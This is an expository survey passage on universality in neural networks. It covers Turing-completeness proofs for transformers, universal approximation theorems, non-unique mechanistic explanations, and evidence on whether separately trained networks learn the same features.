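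### Transformers

Most current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Its central operation, attention, lets each position take a weighted average of information from other positions.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. "Turing complete" is the usual term in this literature for Turing-universal. Each of the transformer's output vectors records the machine's state and the symbol under its head at one step, and the transformer uses these records instead of storing the tape. Adding up the past moves gives the head's current position. The symbol there is the one the machine wrote on its last visit to that cell, and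 attention can look up that step. If the machine has |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the vectors need 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, or 43 for a machine with 10 states and 3 symbols.

The proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers are Turing universal assumes exact arithmetic, an unlimited number of output vectors and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Pérez and colleagues also show that their transformers are not universal with fixed precision.

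*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. The theorem has the same form as the definition of U, with the transformer as U and the prompt as p. The prompt lists instructions for a simple two-tape machine, and the transformer executes them one at a time, recording each step in its output. To prevent the encoding from performing the computation itself, the paper requires that translating the input into tokens take time proportional to the input's length.

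Qiu and colleagues assume hard attention, exact arithmetic and unlimited working text. The number of bits of precision required grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time, so a computation of a million steps needs a small multiple of 20 bits.

Later proofs avoid some of these assumptions but make others:

| Result | What is universal | Main idealisations |
|---|---|---|
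| Siegelmann and Sontag | One recurrent network | Activations with unlimited digits |
| Pérez and colleagues | The class of all transformers | Exact arithmetic, hard attention, unlimited output |
| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer with a suitable prompt | Exact arithmetic, hard attention, unlimited working text |
| Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | A transformer of fixed size and precision | Hard attention, unlimited working text, a context window that grows with the memory the task needs |
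| Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* | Transformers with softmax attention | Precision that grows with the running time, exponentially long working text |

The context window is the recent text the model can use. Li and Wang show that its length has to grow only in proportion to the memory a Turing machine would need, which can be far less than the number of steps the machine takes.

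*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a construction closer to real models, with softmax attention and rounded numbers, but the network must become slightly deeper and wider as the context grows. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

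### Existence and learning

In all these proofs the researchers chose the weights themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof by Pérez's group and suggests that finding the right prompt or training data may fix language models' difficulty in keeping track of a changing state. The theorem doesn't support this, because it guarantees only that some weights would work. A trained model may not have those weights, and there may be no prompt that makes up for the difference. Even Qiu and colleagues' result applies only to the transformer they built.

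Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on tasks that only require simulating a finite-state machine, although their construction can simulate one. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles with a standard search algorithm, to test whether theory could predict what the models learn. Models that periodically replaced their working text with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all of it failed beyond a certain length.

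Older theory suggested that the models in the second group needed more precise numbers, while Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggested that they needed to be larger. Making them larger helped, and moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This result, from one task, suggests that a capacity theorem with realistic assumptions can be a useful guide to training.

### A very large finite machine

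Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, and always chooses the highest-scoring next token. Once the window is full, each new token depends only on the previous 1,000. The number of possible windows is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699.

If the model runs for more steps than there are possible context windows, some window must appear twice. The model will then forever repeat what it did after the first appearance. It is therefore a finite-state machine and not a universal one. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that language models with a finite context are equivalent to finite-state machines. *Big Bird* (2020), a paper on transformers for long texts, makes a similar point about finite precision.

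Halting is decidable for this model in principle, because if it hasn't stopped after slightly more than 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ steps, it never will. Running that many steps is infeasible in practice. A computer that had run a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

The same argument applies to every real computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10^39,000,000,000 possible memory states, so it is also a finite-state machine. Programmers still find it useful to treat it as a universal machine that sometimes runs out of memory. A table of the sums of all pairs of 400-digit numbers would have about 10^800 entries, but the addition method taught in school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. The unbounded description is shorter, and it explains what the finite machine does within its limits.

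The idealisation also helps identify which resource limits a system. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) compare ways of handling text that doesn't fit in a fixed context window. If the system replaces old text with a short summary, it has only a constant amount of memory, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If the text waits in a queue and the model adds one token to the end for each one it removes from the front, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be universal.

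The universality may then come mostly from parts of the system other than the transformer. Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run Python programs is universal whatever the transformer does. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine, whereas a single finite-precision transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length.

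Even unlimited precision is not enough if the right token must win by a fixed margin. In a softmax transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of length n changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For long enough inputs, changing one digit of a sum therefore changes the scores too little to make a different token win by that margin.

Cui and colleagues argue that proofs in which the context window or numerical precision grows with the input don't justify calling a deployed model Turing complete. They are right, because such a proof describes a family of models, with a different one for each input length. These proofs still help researchers work out how much larger a model must be to handle longer problems.

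### Fluids and potential wells that contain other systems

Terence Tao's essay *E pluribus unum* is about universality in the convergence sense, but he also uses the word for a claim about what moving systems can do. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) defines one class of systems as universal for another if every system in the second class has an exact copy inside some system in the first. This copy is called an embedding, and each path of the original system corresponds to a path of the host.

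In *On the universality of potential well dynamics* (2017), Tao considers a particle whose acceleration is −∇V, where V is a potential, like a ball rolling over hills and valleys. He asks which other motions can be embedded in such a system if V can be chosen freely. For motions on a compact space that never come to rest, he shows that this is possible exactly when there is a way of measuring motion that is always positive along the path, as kinetic energy is, and that changes along the path as it would in a potential well. Some potential wells can therefore simulate a universal Turing machine.

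Graça and Zhong (2022) observe that the long-term behaviour of Turing-universal systems is partly uncomputable, and that this differs from chaos. Chaotic systems are hard to forecast because small errors in measuring the starting point grow over time. In a Turing-universal system, there are questions about the future that no general method can answer, even if we know the starting point exactly.

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao (2017), in *On the universality of the incompressible Euler equation on compact manifolds*, asked which systems of the form dy/dt = B(y, y) they can contain, where y is a list of n numbers and B is quadratic in them. The answer is exactly the systems that conserve a suitable energy. One example, which Tao calls a pump gate, is

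dy₁/dt = −y₁y₂ and dy₂/dt = y₁².

Here energy moves from y₁ to y₂ while y₁² + y₂² stays constant. The fluid copy has the velocity field y₁(t)u₁ + y₂(t)u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are fixed flow patterns.

Here we can adjust the space the fluid moves in. The pump needs a four-dimensional space with a specially chosen way of measuring distance, and the number of dimensions grows as the square of n. Tao stresses that the result does not cover fluids in ordinary three-dimensional space. He also had no Turing-universal example in 2017, partly because equations of this kind behave like an analog computer rather than a digital one.

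González-Prieto and colleagues describe a later three-dimensional example by Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas, who encode a Turing machine's configuration as a point in a disc. Each step of the machine moves the point within the disc. They construct a steady flow that passes through the disc repeatedly, so that a fluid particle starting at the point for one configuration returns at the point for the next. The space is curved and they choose its geometry to suit the construction, so the result does not cover ordinary fluids such as water in a tank.

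Tao's larger aim was to use computation inside a fluid to produce blow-up, in which a smooth flow develops infinite speeds in finite time. González-Prieto and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet produced blow-up in this way. Universality alone would not guarantee blow-up, since a system can simulate any computer without its speeds becoming infinite.

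## Universal approximation

Turing universality concerns machines that work on strings of symbols, whereas the best-known claim about what neural networks can represent concerns continuous functions, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is a list of d numbers, σ is the activation function, and the w's, b's and α's are adjustable weights and biases. The **universal approximation theorem** is

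∀f ∀ε > 0 ∃N, α, w, b ∀x ∈ K: |G(x) − f(x)| < ε.

For every continuous function f on a bounded, closed region K and every margin of error ε, there is a network whose output is within ε of f at every point of K.

The size N comes after f and ε in the formula, so it can depend on both. No single size is enough for every target. With one input, a network of N ReLU units has at most N bends, so it can't follow a zigzag between 0 and 1 with 2N peaks, and its error somewhere is at least 1/2. The region has to be closed because 1/x is continuous for every x above 0 but grows without limit as x approaches 0, and a network's output can't do that.

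### Which activation functions work

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for any continuous activation function that approaches 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, with K as the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1. The proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't show how to build the network. Cybenko also applied the result to classification. If we divide the cube into regions, some network can assign points to the right regions with the total volume of misclassified points as small as we like. That volume generally can't be zero, because the network's output is continuous and can't jump at a border.

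*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a version of the theorem for any closed and bounded region and for activation functions that may jump. It concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be poor learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input doesn't determine. It also concluded that the successes of neural networks up to then were "not just flukes". The theorem is weak evidence for that, since polynomials have the same approximation property but have not had the same successes.

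Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that a piecewise continuous activation function bounded on every bounded interval gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial. This result covers ReLU, unlike earlier theorems for bounded activation functions.

One direction is easy. If σ(z) = z², every network computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many units it has, and no such polynomial gets closer to x³ than 0.25 everywhere on [−1, 1]. For the other direction, suppose σ is smooth and not a polynomial, and choose a point θ where its second derivative σ″ is not zero. For small h,

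[σ(θ + hx) + σ(θ − hx) − 2σ(θ)] / (h²σ″(θ)) ≈ x².

The left side is a network with three hidden units, one of which ignores the input. Similar combinations give x³, x⁴ and every higher power, so networks can approximate every polynomial. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as we like, which completes the argument for one input. Leshno and colleagues then extend the result to several inputs and to activation functions that are not smooth.

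The proof therefore relies on polynomials being universal approximators too. A network with a fixed polynomial activation fails to be one only because the degree of the polynomials it computes can't grow.

Universal approximation can also fail when units have no biases. Leshno and colleagues give the example of units that compute sin(wx). Every sum of such units is 0 at x = 0, so it differs from cos x by 1 there.

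### Approximating x²

A construction for x² on [0, 1] shows how the theorem works in practice. Divide the interval into n equal pieces and join the points of the curve at the ends of each piece with straight lines. The slope is 1/n on the first piece and increases by 2/n at each later one, so a network with n ReLU units computes the joined lines exactly:

f_n(x) = (1/n) ReLU(x) + (2/n) [ReLU(x − 1/n) + … + ReLU(x − (n − 1)/n)].

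On a piece that runs from a to b, the error is f_n(x) − x² = (x − a)(b − x). This is largest in the middle, where both factors equal 1/(2n), so the maximum error is 1/(4n²). For n = 10 it is 0.0025, which is the error at x = 0.25, where the network gives 0.065 and the true value is 0.0625. Using ten times as many units reduces the maximum error a hundredfold.

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, computes the same joined lines with far fewer units by using more layers. Let g be the "tooth" function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each layer applies g to the result of the layer before, which doubles the number of teeth. The output adds up

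x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …,

and after m layers this equals f_n with n = 2^m. Each layer needs three ReLU units, if the output can read from every layer.

| Network | Hidden units | Largest error on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 10 | 0.0025 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 1,024 | 0.00000024 |
| ReLU, ten hidden layers | 30 | 0.00000024 |
| Exponential, one hidden layer | 3 | 0.0008 |

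The last row uses Leshno and colleagues' argument with σ(z) = e^z and h = 0.1, which gives 100e^(0.1x) + 100e^(−0.1x) − 200. With h = 0.01, the same three units have an error of about 0.000008, but the output weights rise to 10,000 and 20,000. If h kept shrinking, rounding errors on a real computer would eventually ruin the approximation. Cybenko's theorem likewise sets no limit on the size of the weights.

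### Transformers

The classical theorems let the width of one layer grow. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a version for transformers in which the width stays fixed and the number of layers grows. With only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units per position in each layer, a deep enough transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors on a closed, bounded region.

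A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Without position information, shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the transformer cannot treat the first word differently from the last. Adding a trainable vector to the input at each position removes this restriction.

The proof divides the space of inputs into small cubes and approximates the target by a function that is constant on each. This is difficult because the right output for a word depends on the whole sequence. In Yun and colleagues' example, a general transformer must be able to treat the "I" in "I am happy" differently from the "I" in "I am Bob". They show that, for almost all the cubes, attention layers can give each word a number that is unique to its sentence. The layers that work on one position at a time can then turn each number into the required output.

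The error in this theorem is an average over the region, so it can be large on a small part of the region. The construction also needs a very deep network. For vectors with d entries and cubes of side δ, the attention step alone takes δ^(−d) + 1 layers, or about 10 billion for d = 10 and δ = 0.1.

### Approximation and computation

Yun and colleagues point out that neither universal approximation nor Turing universality implies the other. A single universal Turing machine reproduces all its targets exactly, on inputs of any length. Under the approximation theorem, each target and margin of error may require a different network, and every network has a fixed number of inputs. For example, a network that adds two ten-digit numbers, with one input per digit, has no input for an eleventh digit.

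The approximation theorem applies even to functions that no Turing machine can compute. Let H be the number between 0 and 1 whose k-th decimal digit is 1 if the k-th computer program halts and 0 if it runs forever, and let f(x) = H for every x. For any ε > 0 there is a network within ε of f, since the network only has to output a constant that matches enough of the first digits of H. But no algorithm can find such a network for every ε, because it would solve the halting problem.

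### What the theorem leaves out

Cybenko proved only that a suitable network exists, and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Later work supports his suspicion for general targets. To approximate every function of d inputs that has s bounded derivatives to within an error of ε, a network needs roughly ε^(−d/s) units. For ε = 0.01 and s = 2, that is 10 units for one input, 10 billion for ten inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, ignoring constant factors. Yarotsky notes that this growth, known as the **curse of dimensionality**, is unavoidable if the weights have to vary continuously with the target.

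*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) identifies a large set of targets for which the growth is much slower. We can write a function as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Let C be the sum of the waves' strengths, each multiplied by its frequency. If C is finite, a network with one hidden layer of N sigmoidal units can reach an average squared error of order C²/N, whatever the number of inputs d. If we instead fix N functions in advance and adjust only their weights, the error for the worst such target falls no faster than N^(−2/d). For d = 20, reducing that error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many functions, while the network needs only ten times as many units. The network's error bound can still depend strongly on dimension, because C can grow very quickly with d. The bound applies only to targets with finite C, and Barron's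 result does not establish whether a given practical task meets that condition.

The theorem also says nothing about training. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide a trained network's error into three parts:

- **Approximation error** is the error of the best network of the chosen size.
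- **Statistical error** arises because the training data are only a sample.
- **Optimization error** is the gap between the training score that the algorithm reaches and the best possible one.

Universal approximation means that the approximation error can be as small as we like if the network is large enough. It does not limit the statistical error or the optimization error. Making the network larger can even increase the statistical error, unless something such as a limit on the weights restrains it.

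Training can fail even with a single ReLU unit. Suppose a network computes αReLU(wx + b) and is trained to output x for inputs between 0 and 1, starting from w = −1 and b = −0.5. Then wx + b is negative for every input, so the output is always 0, and a small change in any of the three weights leaves it at 0. The slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, although α = 1, w = 1 and b = 0 would fit the target exactly. A wide network is unlikely to start with all its units in this state, and proofs that training succeeds depend on assumptions of this kind about size and starting weights. Jiao and colleagues note that many analyses set the optimization error to zero.

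The theorem does not cover inputs outside K. The ten-unit network for x² gives 0 for every negative input, and its slope stays at 1.9 beyond x = 1, so at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2024) stresses that the usual theorems allow the error to grow exponentially, or faster, outside the region, and calls it a common misconception that networks can approximate every continuous function on the whole input space. Networks with ordinary activation functions can't do this even for sin x. A ReLU network, for example, has finitely many bends and is a straight line after the last one, while sin x keeps oscillating.

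Van Nuland also proves that, for most common activation functions, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin, with the same margin of error everywhere. Over the whole input space, unlike on a bounded region, adding a second hidden layer can increase the range of functions that networks can approximate. With sigmoidal units and at least two inputs, some functions computed by networks with two hidden layers, such as a smoothed version of the logical AND, differ somewhere by at least a fixed amount from every network with one hidden layer, whatever its width.

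### One function, many networks

The approximation theorem concerns what a network computes, and interpretability researchers want to know how. The two come apart even in very small networks. On the interval [−1, 1], both of these functions equal x:

A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

B(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1

A has two hidden units, one active only for positive inputs and the other only for negative ones. A researcher might reasonably call them a positive-number detector and a negative-number detector. B has one hidden unit, which is active throughout the interval and so doesn't separate positive from negative inputs. Switching off the first unit in A changes the output only for positive inputs, while switching off the unit in B makes the output −1 for every input.

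A test outside the interval would tell A and B apart, because A(−3) is −3 and B(−3) is −1. But wider testing doesn't always help. The network

ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(−x − c) − c

equals x for every input and every choice of c. Changing c moves the point where one unit takes over from the other, so there are infinitely many networks with identical behaviour and different units.

The networks for x² give a less artificial case. The network with 1,024 units in one layer and the one with 30 units in ten layers compute exactly the same function on [0, 1]. Each unit in the one-layer network switches on at one threshold and stays on. One unit in the last layer of the deep network is active on 256 separate intervals. Neither network contains a copy of the other's units.

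A polynomial's function determines its coefficients, because two polynomials with different coefficients always differ somewhere on the interval. But networks with different weights can compute the same function, so we can't infer that two networks contain the same features from their matching behaviour, or from the fact that both belong to a universal family. Trained networks often do resemble one another, but we have to look inside them to find evidence of that.

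### One network, many explanations

Even a single network may have several explanations of what it does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out only one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

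Their first method started from circuits. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate whose value matches the unit's activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.3 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only values above 0.8. Both interpretations are consistent with the activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

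The other method started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two algorithms have different intermediate steps. For each one, Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of units that could stand for the steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the units' activations, and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 ways of matching steps to units that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

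As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first method, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one under the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

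Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits are counted separately even if they differ by only one harmless connection. But describing a unit as an OR gate is substantively different from describing it as an AND gate. The network itself is not ambiguous, since we know all its weights. The study shows that replicating the output and matching the activations are not strict enough criteria to single out one simplified description.

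Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which having several explanations of a network need not be a problem. On this view, an explanation may only need to predict what the network does or help people control it, and several can do that equally well. For anyone who wants a single explanation, they doubt that choosing the simplest would be enough, because this didn't single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once. They also say that a unique explanation may be unattainable, and compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

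The comparison with mechanics is reassuring only if the competing explanations agree in every case that matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are mathematically equivalent, but explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others, as networks A and B do at x = −3. That possibility is probably acceptable to an engineer who wants to adjust a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, but not to someone who wants a guarantee that a model will never lie.

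Méloux and colleagues left open whether their result carries over to large language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it appears to hold in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper also describes a case in a larger model where several parallel pathways write the same answer, each drawing on a different part of the text, so more than one circuit is correct.

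*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied language models from three families by testing every subset of the small groups of neurons that a typical circuit analysis would report. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The study also switched neurons off in two standard ways, by setting their activations to zero and by replacing them with values from other inputs, and the results for the same neurons disagreed completely. Some of the variety in explanations therefore comes from the researcher's choice of method, not from the network.

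## The claim that networks learn the same features

The universality hypothesis is a claim about which networks training produces. It can be true even though two networks can compute the same function with entirely different units, because training may not produce such pairs.

### Matching units between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran an early test of the idea in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network closely based on AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random initial weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. They then ran the same test images through all four copies and calculated how strongly each unit's activations correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another copy.

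Many units in the first layer had a nearly perfect partner in the other network. Deeper in the network, good partners were rarer:

| Layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit without a partner may still represent something that the other network also represents. Suppose an image has four independent properties, and network A has one unit for each. Each of the four units in network B responds to all four properties with equal strength, but with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. Every unit in B then has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every unit in A, so no pair exceeds the threshold. Yet weighted sums of B's units reproduce A's units exactly.

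Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. About five units were enough for a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspaces in different networks, but the individual units differ. They also found some rare features in one network with no counterpart in the other. In layers 3 to 5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or their method had failed.

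### The third claim of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues gave the hypothesis its present form in 2020, as the last of three claims in *Zoom In*. The first two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

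Researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network learns edge detectors, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. For later layers, Olah and colleagues pointed to two families of units, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The second family responds to fine detail on one side of a small patch and smooth colour on the other, as at the border between a sharp object and a blurred background. Both families also formed in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

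The evidence that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 detect curves is much stronger than the evidence that other networks contain the same feature. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for InceptionV1. For example, when they rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. They had not repeated this work across networks. They wrote that a proper test would characterize several features in many models and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Without such a test, they could not say whether the recurring low-level features were "the exception or the rule".

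Edges and curves may be the exception. Almost any system that processes photographs has a use for them, so they are the features most likely to recur even if the hypothesis is false in general.

If the universality hypothesis is true in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models, one at a time. Olah makes a stronger claim in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* than in the essay. He says of a second network that "it's literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together". This can't be exactly true of networks with different designs, because their layers have different sizes, so it has to mean that the weights between matching features follow a similar pattern.

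### Four things that may be the same

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that universality can refer to similarity at several levels, from a network's input–output behaviour down to its individual parts. For the universality hypothesis, four internal things matter:

| What may be the same | What a match means | How researchers test it |
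|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | A unit in one network is active on the same inputs as a unit in the other. | Correlate activations, unit by unit. |
| Feature directions | A weighted combination of units in one network corresponds to one in the other. | Predict one network's activations from the other's, or compare dictionaries of features. |
| Algorithms | Both networks go through the same kind of intermediate steps. | Work out the steps from the weights, then remove parts and see what fails. |
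| Similarities between inputs | Inputs that are close together in one network are close together in the other. | Compare kernels or lists of nearest neighbours. |

Two networks can have the same features but differ in which objects they represent as most similar. Suppose networks A and B each have one unit for colour and one for shape. In A the colour unit ranges from 0 to 10 and the shape unit from 0 to 1, and in B the ranges are swapped. A then represents a red square as closer to a red circle than to a blue square, while B does the opposite.

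### One algorithm, different features

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a task for which they could work out the networks' whole algorithm. The task used groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The networks received two operations from a group, a and b, and had to output ab, the single operation that has the same effect as both together.

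The algorithm they found relies on what mathematicians call a representation of the group. This is a rule ρ that assigns each operation a square matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. The network

1. looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and
3. gives each possible answer c a score, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c.

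The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Adding hours on a clock face is a simple case. ρ can represent hour h as a rotation by 30kh degrees, where k is a whole number, and the score of answer c is 2 cos(30k(a + b − c)°). For 9 o'clock plus 5 hours, the right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 2 whether k is 1 or 5, while the wrong answer 3 o'clock scores 1.73 if k = 1 and −1.73 if k = 5. A network could use either value, or both. If it uses only k = 1, its internal code for 3 o'clock is closest to those for 2 and 4. If it uses only k = 5, that code is closest to those for 8 and 10. The two networks would use the same algorithm but differ in their features and in which inputs they represent as similar.

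Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed a network that combines rearrangements of five cards, and found that it used two representations. The "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 were used for the sign representation, 119 were used for the standard one and 2 were always off. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined rearrangement, from the hidden units raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the parts that their account treats as noise did not raise the loss, and often lowered it.

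They then trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and ran another 50 seeds on the five-card group, about 100 networks in all. All the networks they analyzed used a version of this algorithm, but different runs used different representations. The five-card group has six suitable representations. Over the 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations appeared most often, three others appeared less often, and the largest never appeared. Most runs used two representations, but some used more.

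Chughtai and colleagues use this result to distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. **Strong universality** is the claim that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. **Weak universality** is the claim that common principles govern what models learn, but that each model implements them in features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. Their results support the weak version and contradict the strong one, since changing the random seed was enough to change the features.

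The choice was not completely random. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first. They also used the standard representation more often than another of the same size that performs better for a given total size of weights, so training does not always produce the best available feature.

This task is unusually favourable to weak universality because the complete list of possible representations is known in advance from mathematics. Researchers can check which of them a new network uses, but they have no such list for photographs or English text.

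### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared neurons in five copies each of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They varied only the random seed between copies of each model because larger differences, such as in design or training data, should make matches rarer.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neurons across five copies of a model trained from different random seeds, using their activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, it found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance, so the paper repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of that layer's neurons. It called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded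 this baseline by more than 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3 percent, met this condition. The figure was also 1.3 percent in Pythia-160m, a small open model, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. These percentages depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled place to put it.

The neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. The recurring neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of units that each respond to one specific thing. The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as they would if each neuron added up many unrelated contributions.

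This result comes from small, old models (GPT-2 dates from 2019) and concerns only single neurons. If a model spreads each feature over many neurons, two separately trained copies could share most of their feature directions and still have few matching neurons.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Separate research examines whether different networks represent the same inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and text are like shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

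Their main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. To compare an image model with a language model, they take captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they list the ten most similar images according to the image model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the share of the ten captions that belong to the listed images, averaged across all images.

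In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of image models. Among the 78 image models they compared, the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations more similar to each other's than the weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Another is that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, so large networks are more likely to arrive at the same one. This argument assumes there is a single best representation and training finds it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to. Huh and colleagues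 also point out that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Correcting for size

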